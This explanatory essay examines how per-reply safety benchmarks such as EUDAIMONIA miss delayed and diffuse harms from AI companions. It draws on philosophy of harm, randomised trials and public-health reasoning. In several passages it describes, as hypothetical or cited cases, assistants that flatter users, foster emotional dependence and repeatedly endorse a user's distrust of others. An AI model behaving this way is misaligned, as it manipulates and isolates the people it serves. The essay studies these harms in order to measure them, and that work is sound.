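# Delayed and Diffuse Harms, and Why Short-Horizon Harm Measures Miss Them

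## What a harm measure is, and what makes a harm delayed or diffuse

AI developers and outside researchers test chatbots and other AI systems for harm mostly by collecting replies and scoring them one at a time. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, describe a case that these tests miss. A college student talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety evaluations, but the system gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependencies. Suppose the student saw friends five times a week in autumn and only twice a week by spring. A reviewer who checked the log one reply at a time would still find nothing to flag.

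The case is hypothetical, and results from studies of real users are mixed on whether assistants reduce human contact. It is still useful because it is unclear at first what it would mean to say that the assistant harmed the student.

### Harm as a comparison

The drop from five meetings to two may have another cause, such as a harder course or friends moving away. The philosopher Daniel Immerman describes a similar case in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. A patient with a worsening disease receives a treatment and keeps getting worse, but more slowly than they would have without it. A before-and-after comparison would count the treatment as a harm, even though it helped. Medical researchers avoid this error by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

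The most popular definition of harm among philosophers, the counterfactual comparative account, likewise holds that an event harms a person overall exactly when it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Hanna (2016) defends this account in *Harm*. By this definition, the assistant harmed the student if the student would otherwise have had a fuller social life, but not if the friends would have drifted away anyway.

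Whether something counts as a harm can depend on what "otherwise" is taken to mean. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a chosen default action, such as giving a placebo when the question is about a drug. For an assistant, the default might be no assistant at all, or the same assistant with a less flattering manner. Immerman discusses a case that shows how this choice can go wrong, in which a man chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered. Compared with dismemberment, the choking counts as a benefit. Immerman concludes that the baseline should be neutral, roughly what would have happened had the man done nothing to his victim. A developer who compares a new model only with a worse old one could make the same mistake.

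Richens and colleagues also turn the definition into a formula. For an action *a* and a default action *d*, the expected harm is

E[ max(0, U(*d*) − U(*a*)) ],

where U is how well the person fares under each action. The maximum means that only people who would have done better under the default add to the total. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so again 80% survive. But half of the people whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, which makes its expected harm 0.1, or one patient in ten. Treatment 1 harms nobody. An average outcome is benefit minus harm, and a good average can therefore conceal people who are worse off.

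*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a condition to the comparative account, which is that the person must also fall below some default level of welfare. On that view, a student whose social life goes from very rich to ordinary has lost something but has not been harmed. Adam Wingårdh objects to the comparative account in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most ordinary cases there is no fact about whether the victim would have been better off. His objection is strongest against claims about one named person. Claims about how a group fares on average are easier to test, and most of the evidence on AI systems concerns group averages.

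### Delayed, diffuse and aggregate-only harm

A *harm measure* is a rule that turns observations of an AI system's use into a number meant to indicate how much harm the system does. The number stands in for a *target outcome*, the state of people or society that matters, such as loneliness after three months. The *horizon* is the length of time after the interaction that a measure or study covers. A *per-interaction score* is a harm measure computed from a single reply or conversation, without data on what happens to the person afterwards.

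*Delayed harm* appears only after the interaction that contributed to it is over. A pupil who lets an assistant solve the exercises every week hands in correct work all term, then does badly in the exam.

A *diffuse harm* is spread so thinly across people or occasions that no single case reveals it. Suppose an assistant's advice leads to one fewer phone call to a friend per thousand users each week. With a hundred million users, that is 100,000 fewer calls a week, but nobody could trace any particular missing call to the assistant. A harm can be both delayed and diffuse, as the harm to the student would be if many students suffered a milder version of it.

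*Aggregate-only harm* is a diffuse harm to a group that need not make any member worse off. If a thousand pupils ask the same assistant for story ideas, each story may improve while the stories grow more alike. Examining any one pupil's story would not reveal this loss of variety.

Not every slow change is a harm. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that modest effects can become serious when they persist or extend across large populations. They also point out that people often want advice to change them, and that a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. An assessment has to name the adverse outcome first and then examine whether AI use contributes to it.

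### How a benchmark turns replies into a score

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual interactions for the sort of behaviour that makes the student's companion worrying. The researchers first wrote a code of conduct, after listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and discussions with trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect its users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations for no benefit to the user. The researchers then turned the code into design requirements that a judge can apply to a single reply. One forbids unsolicited flattery, and another forbids a chatbot from offering itself to a distressed user as a replacement for human company. The benchmark includes nine requirements and leaves out rules about excessive notifications and usage limits, which concern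 the wider product or long-term use.

The test messages come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A chain of language models, the cheapest first, searched 1.4 million English messages for casual talk in which ChatGPT's first reply had broken a requirement. Removing duplicates and mislabelled messages left 322 opening messages. Models then rewrote near-misses into 647 more. Seven people who tried to pick the real message out of a pair succeeded 29% of the time, worse than guessing. Three older models then answered the messages, and each requirement that any of them broke became a check for that message. This gave 3,147 checks on 969 messages.

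The researchers score a model by having it write one reply to each message. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judges for each check whether the reply breaks the requirement. The *violation rate* is the share of checks the model fails. Across 26 models, the rate ranged from 67.3% for xAI's Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, which xAI released 19 months later.

On 90 replies that people also labelled, the judge agreed with the human labels 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (88.9%). In a second study, the judge matched people on only 70% of verdicts about flattery, although two people agreed on 90%. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in almost the same order, but one of them, GPT-5.4, was stricter with every model, by 2.1 to 12.8 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular rate. When the researchers paraphrased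 18 of the messages, the verdict flipped in 71 of 324 comparisons.

Because an opening message tests only the start of a conversation, Huang and colleagues added a test on later turns. They found 229 WildChat conversations, two to five turns long, in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violation but a later one did. Sixteen models wrote a reply at every turn, with ChatGPT's original replies as the history. Grok-4.7 again had the lowest violation rate. Its rate rose to 20.1%, partly because each check covered several replies and gave models more chances to fail. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from sixth place to fourteenth.

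### From a low score to low harm

Huang and colleagues report that Grok-4.7 has the lowest violation rate, but they do not conclude that it does its users little harm. They describe the behaviours they score as precursors of harm, and write that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. Li and colleagues identify the more general mistake of concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in the sample.

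Passing a test is strong evidence that a system is harmless only if harmful systems rarely pass, and the score doesn't measure how often they do. Suppose someone thinks a companion app is equally likely to be harmless or to slowly isolate its users, and a harmless app passes a reply-by-reply test 95% of the time. If an isolating app passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the app is harmless from 50% to about 90%. If an isolating app passes 90% of the time, because each of its replies is pleasant and unobjectionable, a pass raises that probability only to about 51%.

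Checking whether a score tracks its target outcome takes a separate study that measures that outcome. Measurement researchers call this predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. It differs from repeatability, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of its subject, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. Agreement between judges on EUDAIMONIA is evidence that its score is fairly repeatable. The psychologists' advice, together with older research linking flattery and self-disclosure to attachment, gives some reason to expect a connection between the score and harm. No one has measured how strong that connection is, or whether halving the violation rate would make anyone less lonely.

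EUDAIMONIA is typical in this respect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and report that few if any benchmarks have gone through this kind of validation. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Two benchmarks may disagree only because they use different but reasonable definitions of "bias". In that case, someone who reads that a model has "low bias" still does not know which kind of bias is low.

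The problem hardly arises for some harms. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that if the concern is that a system produces illegal content, classifying the content completes the evaluation. The problem arises when the harm lies in the effect on the user. Even then, they consider inexpensive tests of single replies useful, provided that experiments with people have first linked the behaviour to a human outcome.

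### Random assignment and standard deviation units

Such experiments have to separate the AI system's effects from those of everything else in people's lives. Comparing heavy users with light users does not do this. Li and colleagues note that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both.

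Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers flip a coin, or have a computer draw lots, to decide which volunteers get the assistant and which join the *control group*, which gets the alternative (possibly nothing). Because the draw doesn't depend on how lonely anyone was beforehand, the two groups end up with roughly equal proportions of lonely people. With only ten volunteers, chance can easily make the groups uneven. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* explains that the groups become more alike as they grow, and that statistical methods then estimate how likely it is that chance alone produced the difference between them. (J-PAL is a research network whose members have run more than 1,100 such studies of social programmes.) The control group thus shows what would have happened, on average, to the group given the assistant if they had got the alternative, which is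 the "otherwise" in the definition of harm.

This comparison is imperfect. The difference between the groups' averages is benefit minus harm, so it can be zero while some people gain and others lose. *Spillover*, an effect on people who did not get the treatment, can also distort the comparison. If a student with the assistant stops calling a friend in the control group, the friend becomes lonelier too, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

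Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers often report results in *standard deviation (SD) units*. The SD describes how much people typically differ on a measure. In a bell curve, about 95% of values lie within two SDs of the average, according to the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. An effect in SD units is the difference between the two group averages divided by the SD within the groups, which is the HTA Glossary's definition of the standardised mean difference. Suppose a loneliness scale has an average of 50 and an SD of 10. If the control group averages 50 after three months and the assistant group averages 52, the effect is 0.2 SD. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to being lonelier than about 58% of it.

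That may be minor for one person. But suppose a score above 70 marks severe loneliness, and the assistant shifts everyone by the same 0.2 SD. The share of people above 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.6%. Among ten million users, that is roughly 130,000 more severely lonely people, none of whom could show that the assistant was the reason.

The date of the measurement can matter as much as the number of people. J-PAL describes Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that gave randomly chosen families housing vouchers for use in less poor neighbourhoods. Early studies found that adults who moved felt happier and safer but did not have better jobs or higher incomes. Twenty years after the programme began, tax records showed that children from the families who moved had higher incomes and were more likely to have attended college than children in the comparison group. This delayed effect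 was a benefit, and the early studies could not have detected it.

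## How scoring one interaction at a time loses harm

Suppose the student with the AI companion sends it 2,000 messages between autumn and spring. A per-interaction score for those conversations has the form

S = f(m₁, r₁) + f(m₂, r₂) + … + f(m₂₀₀₀, r₂₀₀₀).

Here m₁ is the student's first message, r₁ is the companion's reply to it, and f is a judge's verdict on that reply, which is 1 if the reply breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing S by 2,000 gives the share of replies that break a rule.

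The harm to the student has a different form:

H = Y(default) − Y(system).

Y is the target outcome, here the number of times a week the student sees friends in spring, and "default" means life without the companion. If the student's weekly meetings fell from five to two, but a harder course alone would have cut them only to four, then Y(default) is 4, Y(system) is 2, and the harm is two meetings a week.

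The score would track the harm if every reply had a fixed effect on Y, whatever came before it, and if f were proportional to that effect. In practice, the score can miss harm in six ways. An effect may appear after observation ends, depend on earlier replies, be too small to flag, occur outside the transcript, or fall on someone other than the user. And when researchers average over users, gains to some can hide losses to others.

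### Late effects and repeated replies

An AI companion can help someone at first but harm them later. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation raises a lonely person's mood by 2 points for one evening. It also makes them a little less likely to arrange to see anyone, which lowers their mood by 0.1 points on each of the next 60 days. The total effect is 2 − 6 = −4 points. A researcher who asks about mood at the end of the conversation records a gain of 2, which is wrong in both direction and size. Scoring one interaction at a time can also miss benefits, since a tutoring system that makes pupils work out the answer may look unhelpful in the transcript but still improve their exam results.

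Multiplying the effect of one reply by the number of replies doesn't work either, because the effect of a reply depends on what came before. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep endorsing the same story and learn which explanations the person accepts. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants usually behave this way.

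A toy model shows how far the total can depart from the parts. Say that each sympathetic reply does 0.01 units of good by itself, but that each *pair* of replies endorsing the same story does 0.001 units of harm, because repetition makes the story more believable. With *n* replies there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the net harm is

0.001 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 − 0.01 × *n*.

Ten replies do slightly more good than harm, 21 do equal amounts of each, and 100 do 3.95 units more harm than good. A judge who reads any one of the 100 replies separately will correctly conclude that it would have done some good if it had been the only one.

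Privacy is a less artificial example. A person might mention their employer in one chat and a medical condition in another. Neither detail reveals much, but together they may be enough to identify the person. A later reply can also reduce harm by correcting a mistake in an earlier one.

Ibrahim and colleagues call a test *static* if it scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, and argue that most safety evaluations are static. By their definition, a test is still static if human judges replace the automated one but see only one reply at a time. They also note that some behaviours, such as a model expressing humanlike desires, sometimes appear only after several turns. Scoring whole conversations would catch those behaviours but miss an effect that builds up across conversations.

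### Small effects rounded to zero

A loss of two meetings a week, spread over 2,000 replies, averages 0.001 meetings a week per reply. No judge would flag a reply for a loss that small, so f is 0 for every reply and S is 0, even though the total harm is two lost meetings a week.

The same rounding can happen across people. Suppose an assistant makes each of a billion users lonelier by 0.02 SD. On the loneliness scale from the earlier example, that is a fifth of a point, and loneliness again becomes a serious problem at 70 points, or 2 SD above the original average. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z SDs, the share of people with a serious problem is

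- before: 1 − Φ(2) = 2.28%
- after: 1 − Φ(1.98) = 2.39%.

The difference is 0.11 percentage points, or about 1.1 million more people with a serious problem.

That figure depends on everyone moving by the same amount. If 1% of users became lonelier by 2 SD and the rest did not change, the average would again rise by 0.02 SD, but half of that 1% would now be above the line, and the number of people above it would rise by about 4.8 million. If the whole shift happened among people far from the line, that number might not rise. A small average effect therefore doesn't determine how many people end up in serious trouble.

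The reasoning comes from public health. In *Beyond Uncertainty Factors*, Schmidt (2013) describes a version for pollutants such as lead. In a population of 260 million with an average IQ of 100 and an SD of 15, about 6 million people score below 70. Schmidt writes that a 5-point fall in the average would add 3.4 million to that group. That figure looks too low, since a bell curve with those values gives an increase of about 6.5 million.

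The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk commonly produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. A risk of one in a thousand among a million people produces 1,000 cases, while one in fifty among 10,000 people produces 200. Doctors usually look for the people at highest risk, and Rose argued that prevention aimed only at them can miss most cases.

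Some evidence suggests that whole populations shift together. Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, compared samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. Hypertension was more common where average blood pressure was higher (a correlation of 0.85). The correlation between average alcohol consumption and the share of heavy drinkers was 0.97, though part of that is built in because heavy drinkers raise the average. The comparison also can't establish that a new technology would affect everyone equally.

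Rose (1993), in *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, also objected to counting cases, arguing that psychiatrists should ask how much of a disorder a person has instead of whether they have it. A cut-off is useful for deciding whom to treat, but the scores form a continuum. From an American survey, he estimated that as much as three-quarters of the social disability connected with depression may arise in people whose scores are too low to count as cases. If loneliness is similar, the 1.1 million new cases could be the smaller part of the harm, and the rest would fall on people who became slightly lonelier but never reached 70 points.

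None of this is evidence that any assistant has an effect of 0.02 SD. Finding out would take a study with tens of thousands of participants.

### Can a harm be too small to notice?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an effect can be harmful even if nobody can feel it. His reasoning would also apply to a fifth of a point on a loneliness scale. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

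Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these torturers do nothing wrong. In his view, pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people. For readers who couldn't accept that pain can worsen unnoticeably, he suggested judging the torturers by what they do together. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew that suggestion and wrote that we never need to appeal to a group's joint effects.

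In the main reply, *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) agrees that the torturers act wrongly but rejects Parfit's explanation. He argues that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that it is hard to see how pain could be worse without feeling worse.

Kagan starts instead with harms that are triggered only when enough people have acted. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change the number of chickens that farms raise, but every 25th purchase leads farms to raise 25 more. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of each purchase is the suffering of one chicken.

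He then argues that pain must work in a similar way. With every switch off, the victim says "no" when asked whether he is in pain. With all thousand on, he says "yes". If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer at every setting. So at least one switch must change how he feels, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

Critics doubt this last step. Gunnemyr objects that the thresholds need not be perceptible, so if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing a threshold need not cause any harm that matters. Other critics, including the philosopher Julia Nefsky, question how far we can rely on people's reports of their own experience. They also suspect that the argument depends on a disputed solution to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how grains can make a heap if adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap.

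Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, tries to avoid both problems. Take a machine with levels from 0 to 1,000, and suppose that no level is worse for the victim than the level just below it. Now compare two lotteries:

- Lottery A picks a level from 0 to 999 at random.
- Lottery B picks a level from 1 to 1,000 at random.

Lotteries A and B give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, but B replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, so B is clearly worse. Yet we can turn A into B by adding one level to every possible result. By assumption, adding one level never makes the victim worse off, so it should be permissible to switch the victim from A to B. Anyone who says that single steps never matter must therefore accept either that some single step does make the victim worse off, or that an act can be wrong even though it is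 certain not to make its victim worse off.

The debate is still open. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses choices that could together prevent serious harm although no single one seems to matter. But we can measure harm without settling much of this debate. If Parfit is right, a judge should give each contribution a tiny harm score, and if Kagan is right, many contributions should get zero and some should get more. Either way, the total is above zero, so a judge who gives every reply a zero gets the total wrong. A developer also has less of an excuse than one torturer among a thousand, because it decides about all the replies at once when it chooses which model to deploy.

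### Losses outside the transcript

The companion's log doesn't record a phone call that the student doesn't make. Ibrahim and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and puts off getting professional help. Every reply may be kind and sensible, but the harm comes from an appointment that never took place, which rereading the replies wouldn't reveal. As Li and colleagues point out, even a complete chat history leaves out how the user interpreted the replies, what other advice they got and what else was happening in their life.

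Ibrahim and colleagues call this a problem of *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scoring replies measures what a model does, but this kind of harm is a change in a person. This can produce false alarms as well as missed harms, because manipulative language in a reply may not have influenced the user. They therefore want researchers to measure people's beliefs, decisions, emotions and dependence directly. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study that did something close to this. It found that flattering AI affected how satisfied people were with their real-world social contact, which transcripts don't record.

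Sometimes the person harmed never uses the system. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The rejected applicant isn't in the conversation and may not know that a model was involved. Researchers who surveyed the recruiters might find only satisfied users.

To include the applicant, H has to be a sum over everyone the system affects. Few studies could follow all those people. Randomised studies usually collect outcomes only from their own participants, so, like the transcript, they can miss harm to anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues add that controlled studies may also miss changes in institutions and professional practices. Properties of a whole group, such as the variety of its ideas, are hard to detect for similar reasons.

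### Gains that hide losses

Suppose a randomised trial gives an assistant to half of its participants. Three months later, 50% of each group are doing well. The average effect is zero, so the assistant could seem harmless.

Kallus (2022) explains in *What's the Harm?* why equal average outcomes in a trial don't show that an assistant harmed no one. If half of the participants do well in both the group with the assistant and the group without it, the assistant may have changed nothing. It may also have helped everyone who would otherwise have done badly and harmed everyone who would otherwise have done well. The trial can't distinguish these cases because researchers only see each person with the assistant or without it.

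The trial does set limits on the share of people harmed. Let p₀ be the share who do well without the assistant and p₁ the share who do well with it. Then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

A harmed person is someone who would do well without the assistant but does badly with it. The share of people harmed can't exceed the share who do well without the assistant (p₀) or the share who do badly with it (1 − p₁). If fewer people do well with the assistant than without it, the share harmed is at least the difference, p₀ − p₁. When p₀ = p₁ = 0.5, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

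Both treatments that Richens and colleagues compare have a p₀ of 50% and a p₁ of 80%, so the limits are 0% and 20%. A doctor could not learn from a trial's survival rates that only Treatment 2 harms anyone.

Adding more participants reduces the role of chance in p₀ and p₁, but Kallus proves that the range itself remains even with unlimited data, except in special cases. Knowing more about the participants does help. Suppose half of them have many friends and half have few:

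| | Do well without the assistant | Do well with the assistant | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** many friends | 90% | 90% | 0–10% |
| few friends | 10% | 10% | 0–10% |
| everyone | 50% | 50% | 0–10% |
| **Case 2:** many friends | 80% | 20% | 60–80% |
| few friends | 20% | 80% | 0–20% |
| everyone | 50% | 50% | 30–50% |

The overall result is 50% and 50% in both cases. From that alone, a researcher could conclude only that the assistant harmed between 0% and 50% of people. A researcher who applies the formula to each group and averages the results can narrow this to at most 10% in Case 1 and at least 30% in Case 2.

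These limits assume no spillover between participants and a yes-or-no outcome, although Kallus gives a version for outcomes on a scale. Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings unless researchers design it well. If researchers test enough groups, at least one will probably seem to be harmed just by chance.

Averages over replies can hide harm in the same way. If 5% of replies break a rule, every user may get an occasional bad reply, or one user in twenty may get only bad replies. A benchmark built from unconnected messages can't distinguish these two cases. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current evaluations for assuming a single "universal" user, when people differ in expertise, background and state of mind, and models respond to some of those differences. They cite research in which language models produced more toxic output in response to African American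 English than to Standard American English. A test written entirely in Standard American English would have missed this difference.

### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for the general tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They think it happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. An employee can copy a dangerous answer, reproduce it and assign it to a team to fix, but can't do the same with a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement. It is also hard to tell how much of that loss the assistant caused, and measuring it requires choices about the outcome, baseline and study length that a test of outputs can avoid.

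They argue that gradual harms deserve attention, but they don't claim these harms are as severe as existential threats. They also warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself, because repetition can strengthen learning, provide useful support and help people pursue their own goals. A pupil who spends 200 hours with a good tutoring system may be much better off for it. So a harm measure that only counted hours or messages would be wrong too, and limiting the length of conversations would not fix most of the problems they describe.

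The argument is persuasive about what tests of outputs leave out, but less persuasive about how much harm there is. Li and colleagues rely heavily on an analogy with social media, which they describe as a source of mechanisms to investigate. They hypothesize that assistants create tighter feedback loops than social media feeds, because an assistant can rewrite its answer in response to a user's latest objection. They also consider the objection that studying people over months is expensive and could delay useful products. They propose matching the evidence required to the product, so that a tool for one isolated task needs much less than a permanent personal adviser.

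### Would a finer scale help?

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. A judge could score a slightly flattering reply 0.001 instead of 0, and the small amounts would add up.

This addresses the rounding problem, but only if the judge is accurate at that scale. Random errors mostly cancel over a million replies, but a consistent bias does not. If the true average harm is 0.001 per reply and the judge always scores 0.01 too high, the total will be eleven times too high. The stricter judge on Huang and colleagues' benchmark showed that biases of that size are realistic. The scores would also need a unit. To decide whether a reply should score 0.001 or 0.002, somebody has to find out how much such replies change people's lives.

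A finer scale leaves the other five losses in place. The judge still scores one reply at the moment the model produces it, and has no information about what the user read last month, whether they called a friend, or how the rejected job applicant is doing. An average of finer scores can hide a badly affected minority just as well as an average of zeros and ones.

A more ambitious version of the proposal gets further. Let W₀ be the outcome we would expect if the student never used the companion, and let Wₜ be the outcome we would expect if the student used it for *t* replies and then stopped. Score reply number *t* as Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ, the expected loss from having one more reply before stopping. When we add up the scores, everything in the middle cancels:

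(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W₁₉₉₉ − W₂₀₀₀) = W₀ − W₂₀₀₀.

The remainder is the expected outcome without the companion minus the expected outcome with it, which is the expected value of H. In the student's case it is 4 − 2 = 2. So scoring replies one at a time can, in principle, give the right total. If W covers later life, takes the whole history into account and includes other people's outcomes, this score avoids five of the six losses.

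W is hard to find. A chess program can score a single move by how much it changes the chance of winning, because its developers have the results of millions of finished games. A judge of chatbot replies would need a similar record of how people fared months after different histories of use, and a way to estimate how they would have fared otherwise. Getting these would require the long studies that the per-reply score was supposed to replace.

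Even a perfect W could miss losses that are offset by gains, because it gives the expected outcome for people with a given history and characteristics. Some of those people may gain while others lose, and Kallus's limits still apply to them.

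## Choosing the outcome, the length and the size of a study

To test whether AI companions leave students with less of a social life, researchers have to decide what to measure, how long to wait before measuring it, and how many students to recruit. A mistake in any of these decisions can make a harmful product look harmless.

### When is a lasting change a harm?

Most people would agree that a student who loses touch with friends is worse off, but other lasting changes are harder to classify. Someone who has used a navigation app for years may be unable to read a map and not mind. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, gives calculators as an example of a tool that does little or no harm to adults who already know the mathematics. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that the danger is people handing over evaluation and judgement without developing new habits that keep them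 able to question the results. It does not consider losing skills a danger in itself, because human thinking has shifted towards more abstract work before. A researcher who accepted this argument would care more about whether users can spot a bad report than whether they can still write one unaided.

One option is to let users judge what counts as harm. They know which skills and relationships matter to them, and an expert who counts every lost skill as damage may overrule a trade the user was glad to make. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) measured users' judgments without leading questions. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads. In 2022 the researchers asked people with and without ads whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, between $5 and $100 in the US, and made a random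 2% of the offers real. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median value users placed on a month of access was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The case for an outside standard is that users may not notice what is happening to them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that skills fade gradually and that everyday use makes the loss feel normal. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people did better on logic problems with ChatGPT's help but overestimated how well they had done. Prices can also be misleading. A student who has lost most of their friends may want more money to give up the companion because they have less to go back to, so the companion's measured value would rise as the harm grew.

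Preferences that the product itself has changed are harder still. Suppose the student enjoyed company in autumn but by spring prefers to be alone, and is content with a life that would have seemed bleak in autumn. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that people's goals can change over months of use, whereas existing methods of training and evaluating models tend to assume fixed preferences. This doesn't settle whether the student's autumn or spring judgment should count. The student has more experience by spring, but the companion may have produced the contentment. A change in taste isn't suspicious by itself, since a good music teacher changes pupils' tastes too.

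Measurement can't resolve this dispute, but researchers can avoid settling it by accident. They can ask participants at the start and end of the study which abilities and relationships they want to keep, and measure those directly. If the student wanted to keep seeing friends, now sees fewer of them and regrets it, the change is a harm by every standard. If the student is happy with the change, the researchers should report the loss and the happiness separately. The case for an outside standard is stronger when the loss harms other people. A doctor who doesn't mind being unable to read a scan unaided still puts patients at risk when the software is wrong.

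### Questionnaires, behaviour and text

Mitchell and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, recommend using questionnaires that psychologists have already *validated*, that is, checked on large groups of people to confirm that the answers track what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Such questionnaires exist for loneliness, mental effort, values and wellbeing, and researchers have recently added some for compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues warn that work in this area has a Western bias, so a questionnaire may work less well outside the West.

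People's reports of their own behaviour can differ from records of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, these people reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group did. But ChatGPT usage data, which about three-quarters of those surveyed agreed to share, showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps some people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The usage data may also be misleading, because they cover only ChatGPT and only the people willing to share them.

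A cheaper option is to have software estimate a person's state from what they type. Mitchell and colleagues think this deserves more work, but they describe current estimates as weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. A person who never mentions feeling low may still feel low. It also matters when a person writes, because someone who raises mental health problems ten times in one conversation may just be curious, while someone who raises them once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble, even though the amount of text is similar. If users pick up an assistant's cheerful style, their messages could also become more cheerful without the users becoming happier.

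### Ways of getting a comparison

Mitchell and colleagues compare three sources of long-run data: controlled trials, field studies of ordinary use, and simulations in which language models play the users. Trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks, and participants drop out and may behave differently if they know researchers are logging their chats. Field studies show natural behaviour on a large scale but can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations expose nobody to harm, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data.

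Studies of real people can be divided more finely:

| Design | What it estimates | Whom it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial that introduces a product | Effect of starting to use it, or of one version compared with another | Volunteers, often new users | Dropout; awareness of being studied; short length |
| Deactivation experiment | Effect of stopping for a while | Existing users willing to stop | Dropout; secret use; the most dependent users may refuse |
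| Panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly | Whether use and outcomes change together | Can include non-users | Other events may change both; dropout |
| Usage logs | Patterns of use | Users of one product | No record of life offline; no random comparison |
| Holdout | Effect of a feature or a set of changes over months or years | A random sample of real users | The product changes; users leave; only the company can run it |
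| Natural experiment, such as a rollout that reaches some towns first | Effect of access that an outside event changed | People whom the event affected | The towns may differ in other ways; the event may be brief |

Zhao and colleagues note that the effect of introducing an AI product becomes harder to test as people who don't already use AI become scarce. Researchers can still randomly assign different versions of an assistant, but a trial that compares a flattering version with a plain one estimates only the effect of flattery. It wouldn't show whether both versions make people lonelier.

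In a deactivation experiment, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in the treatment group and for one day in the control group. The researchers blocked the control group for a day to make the two groups' experiences more alike, so that fewer controls would drop out or guess what the study was expected to find. The extension also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Of the treatment group participants who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

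The $40 condition probably excluded some of the people who depend most on AI. A deactivation experiment also estimates the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started. If a friendship lapsed during a year of heavy use, two weeks without the assistant may not revive it, in which case the experiment would understate the harm.

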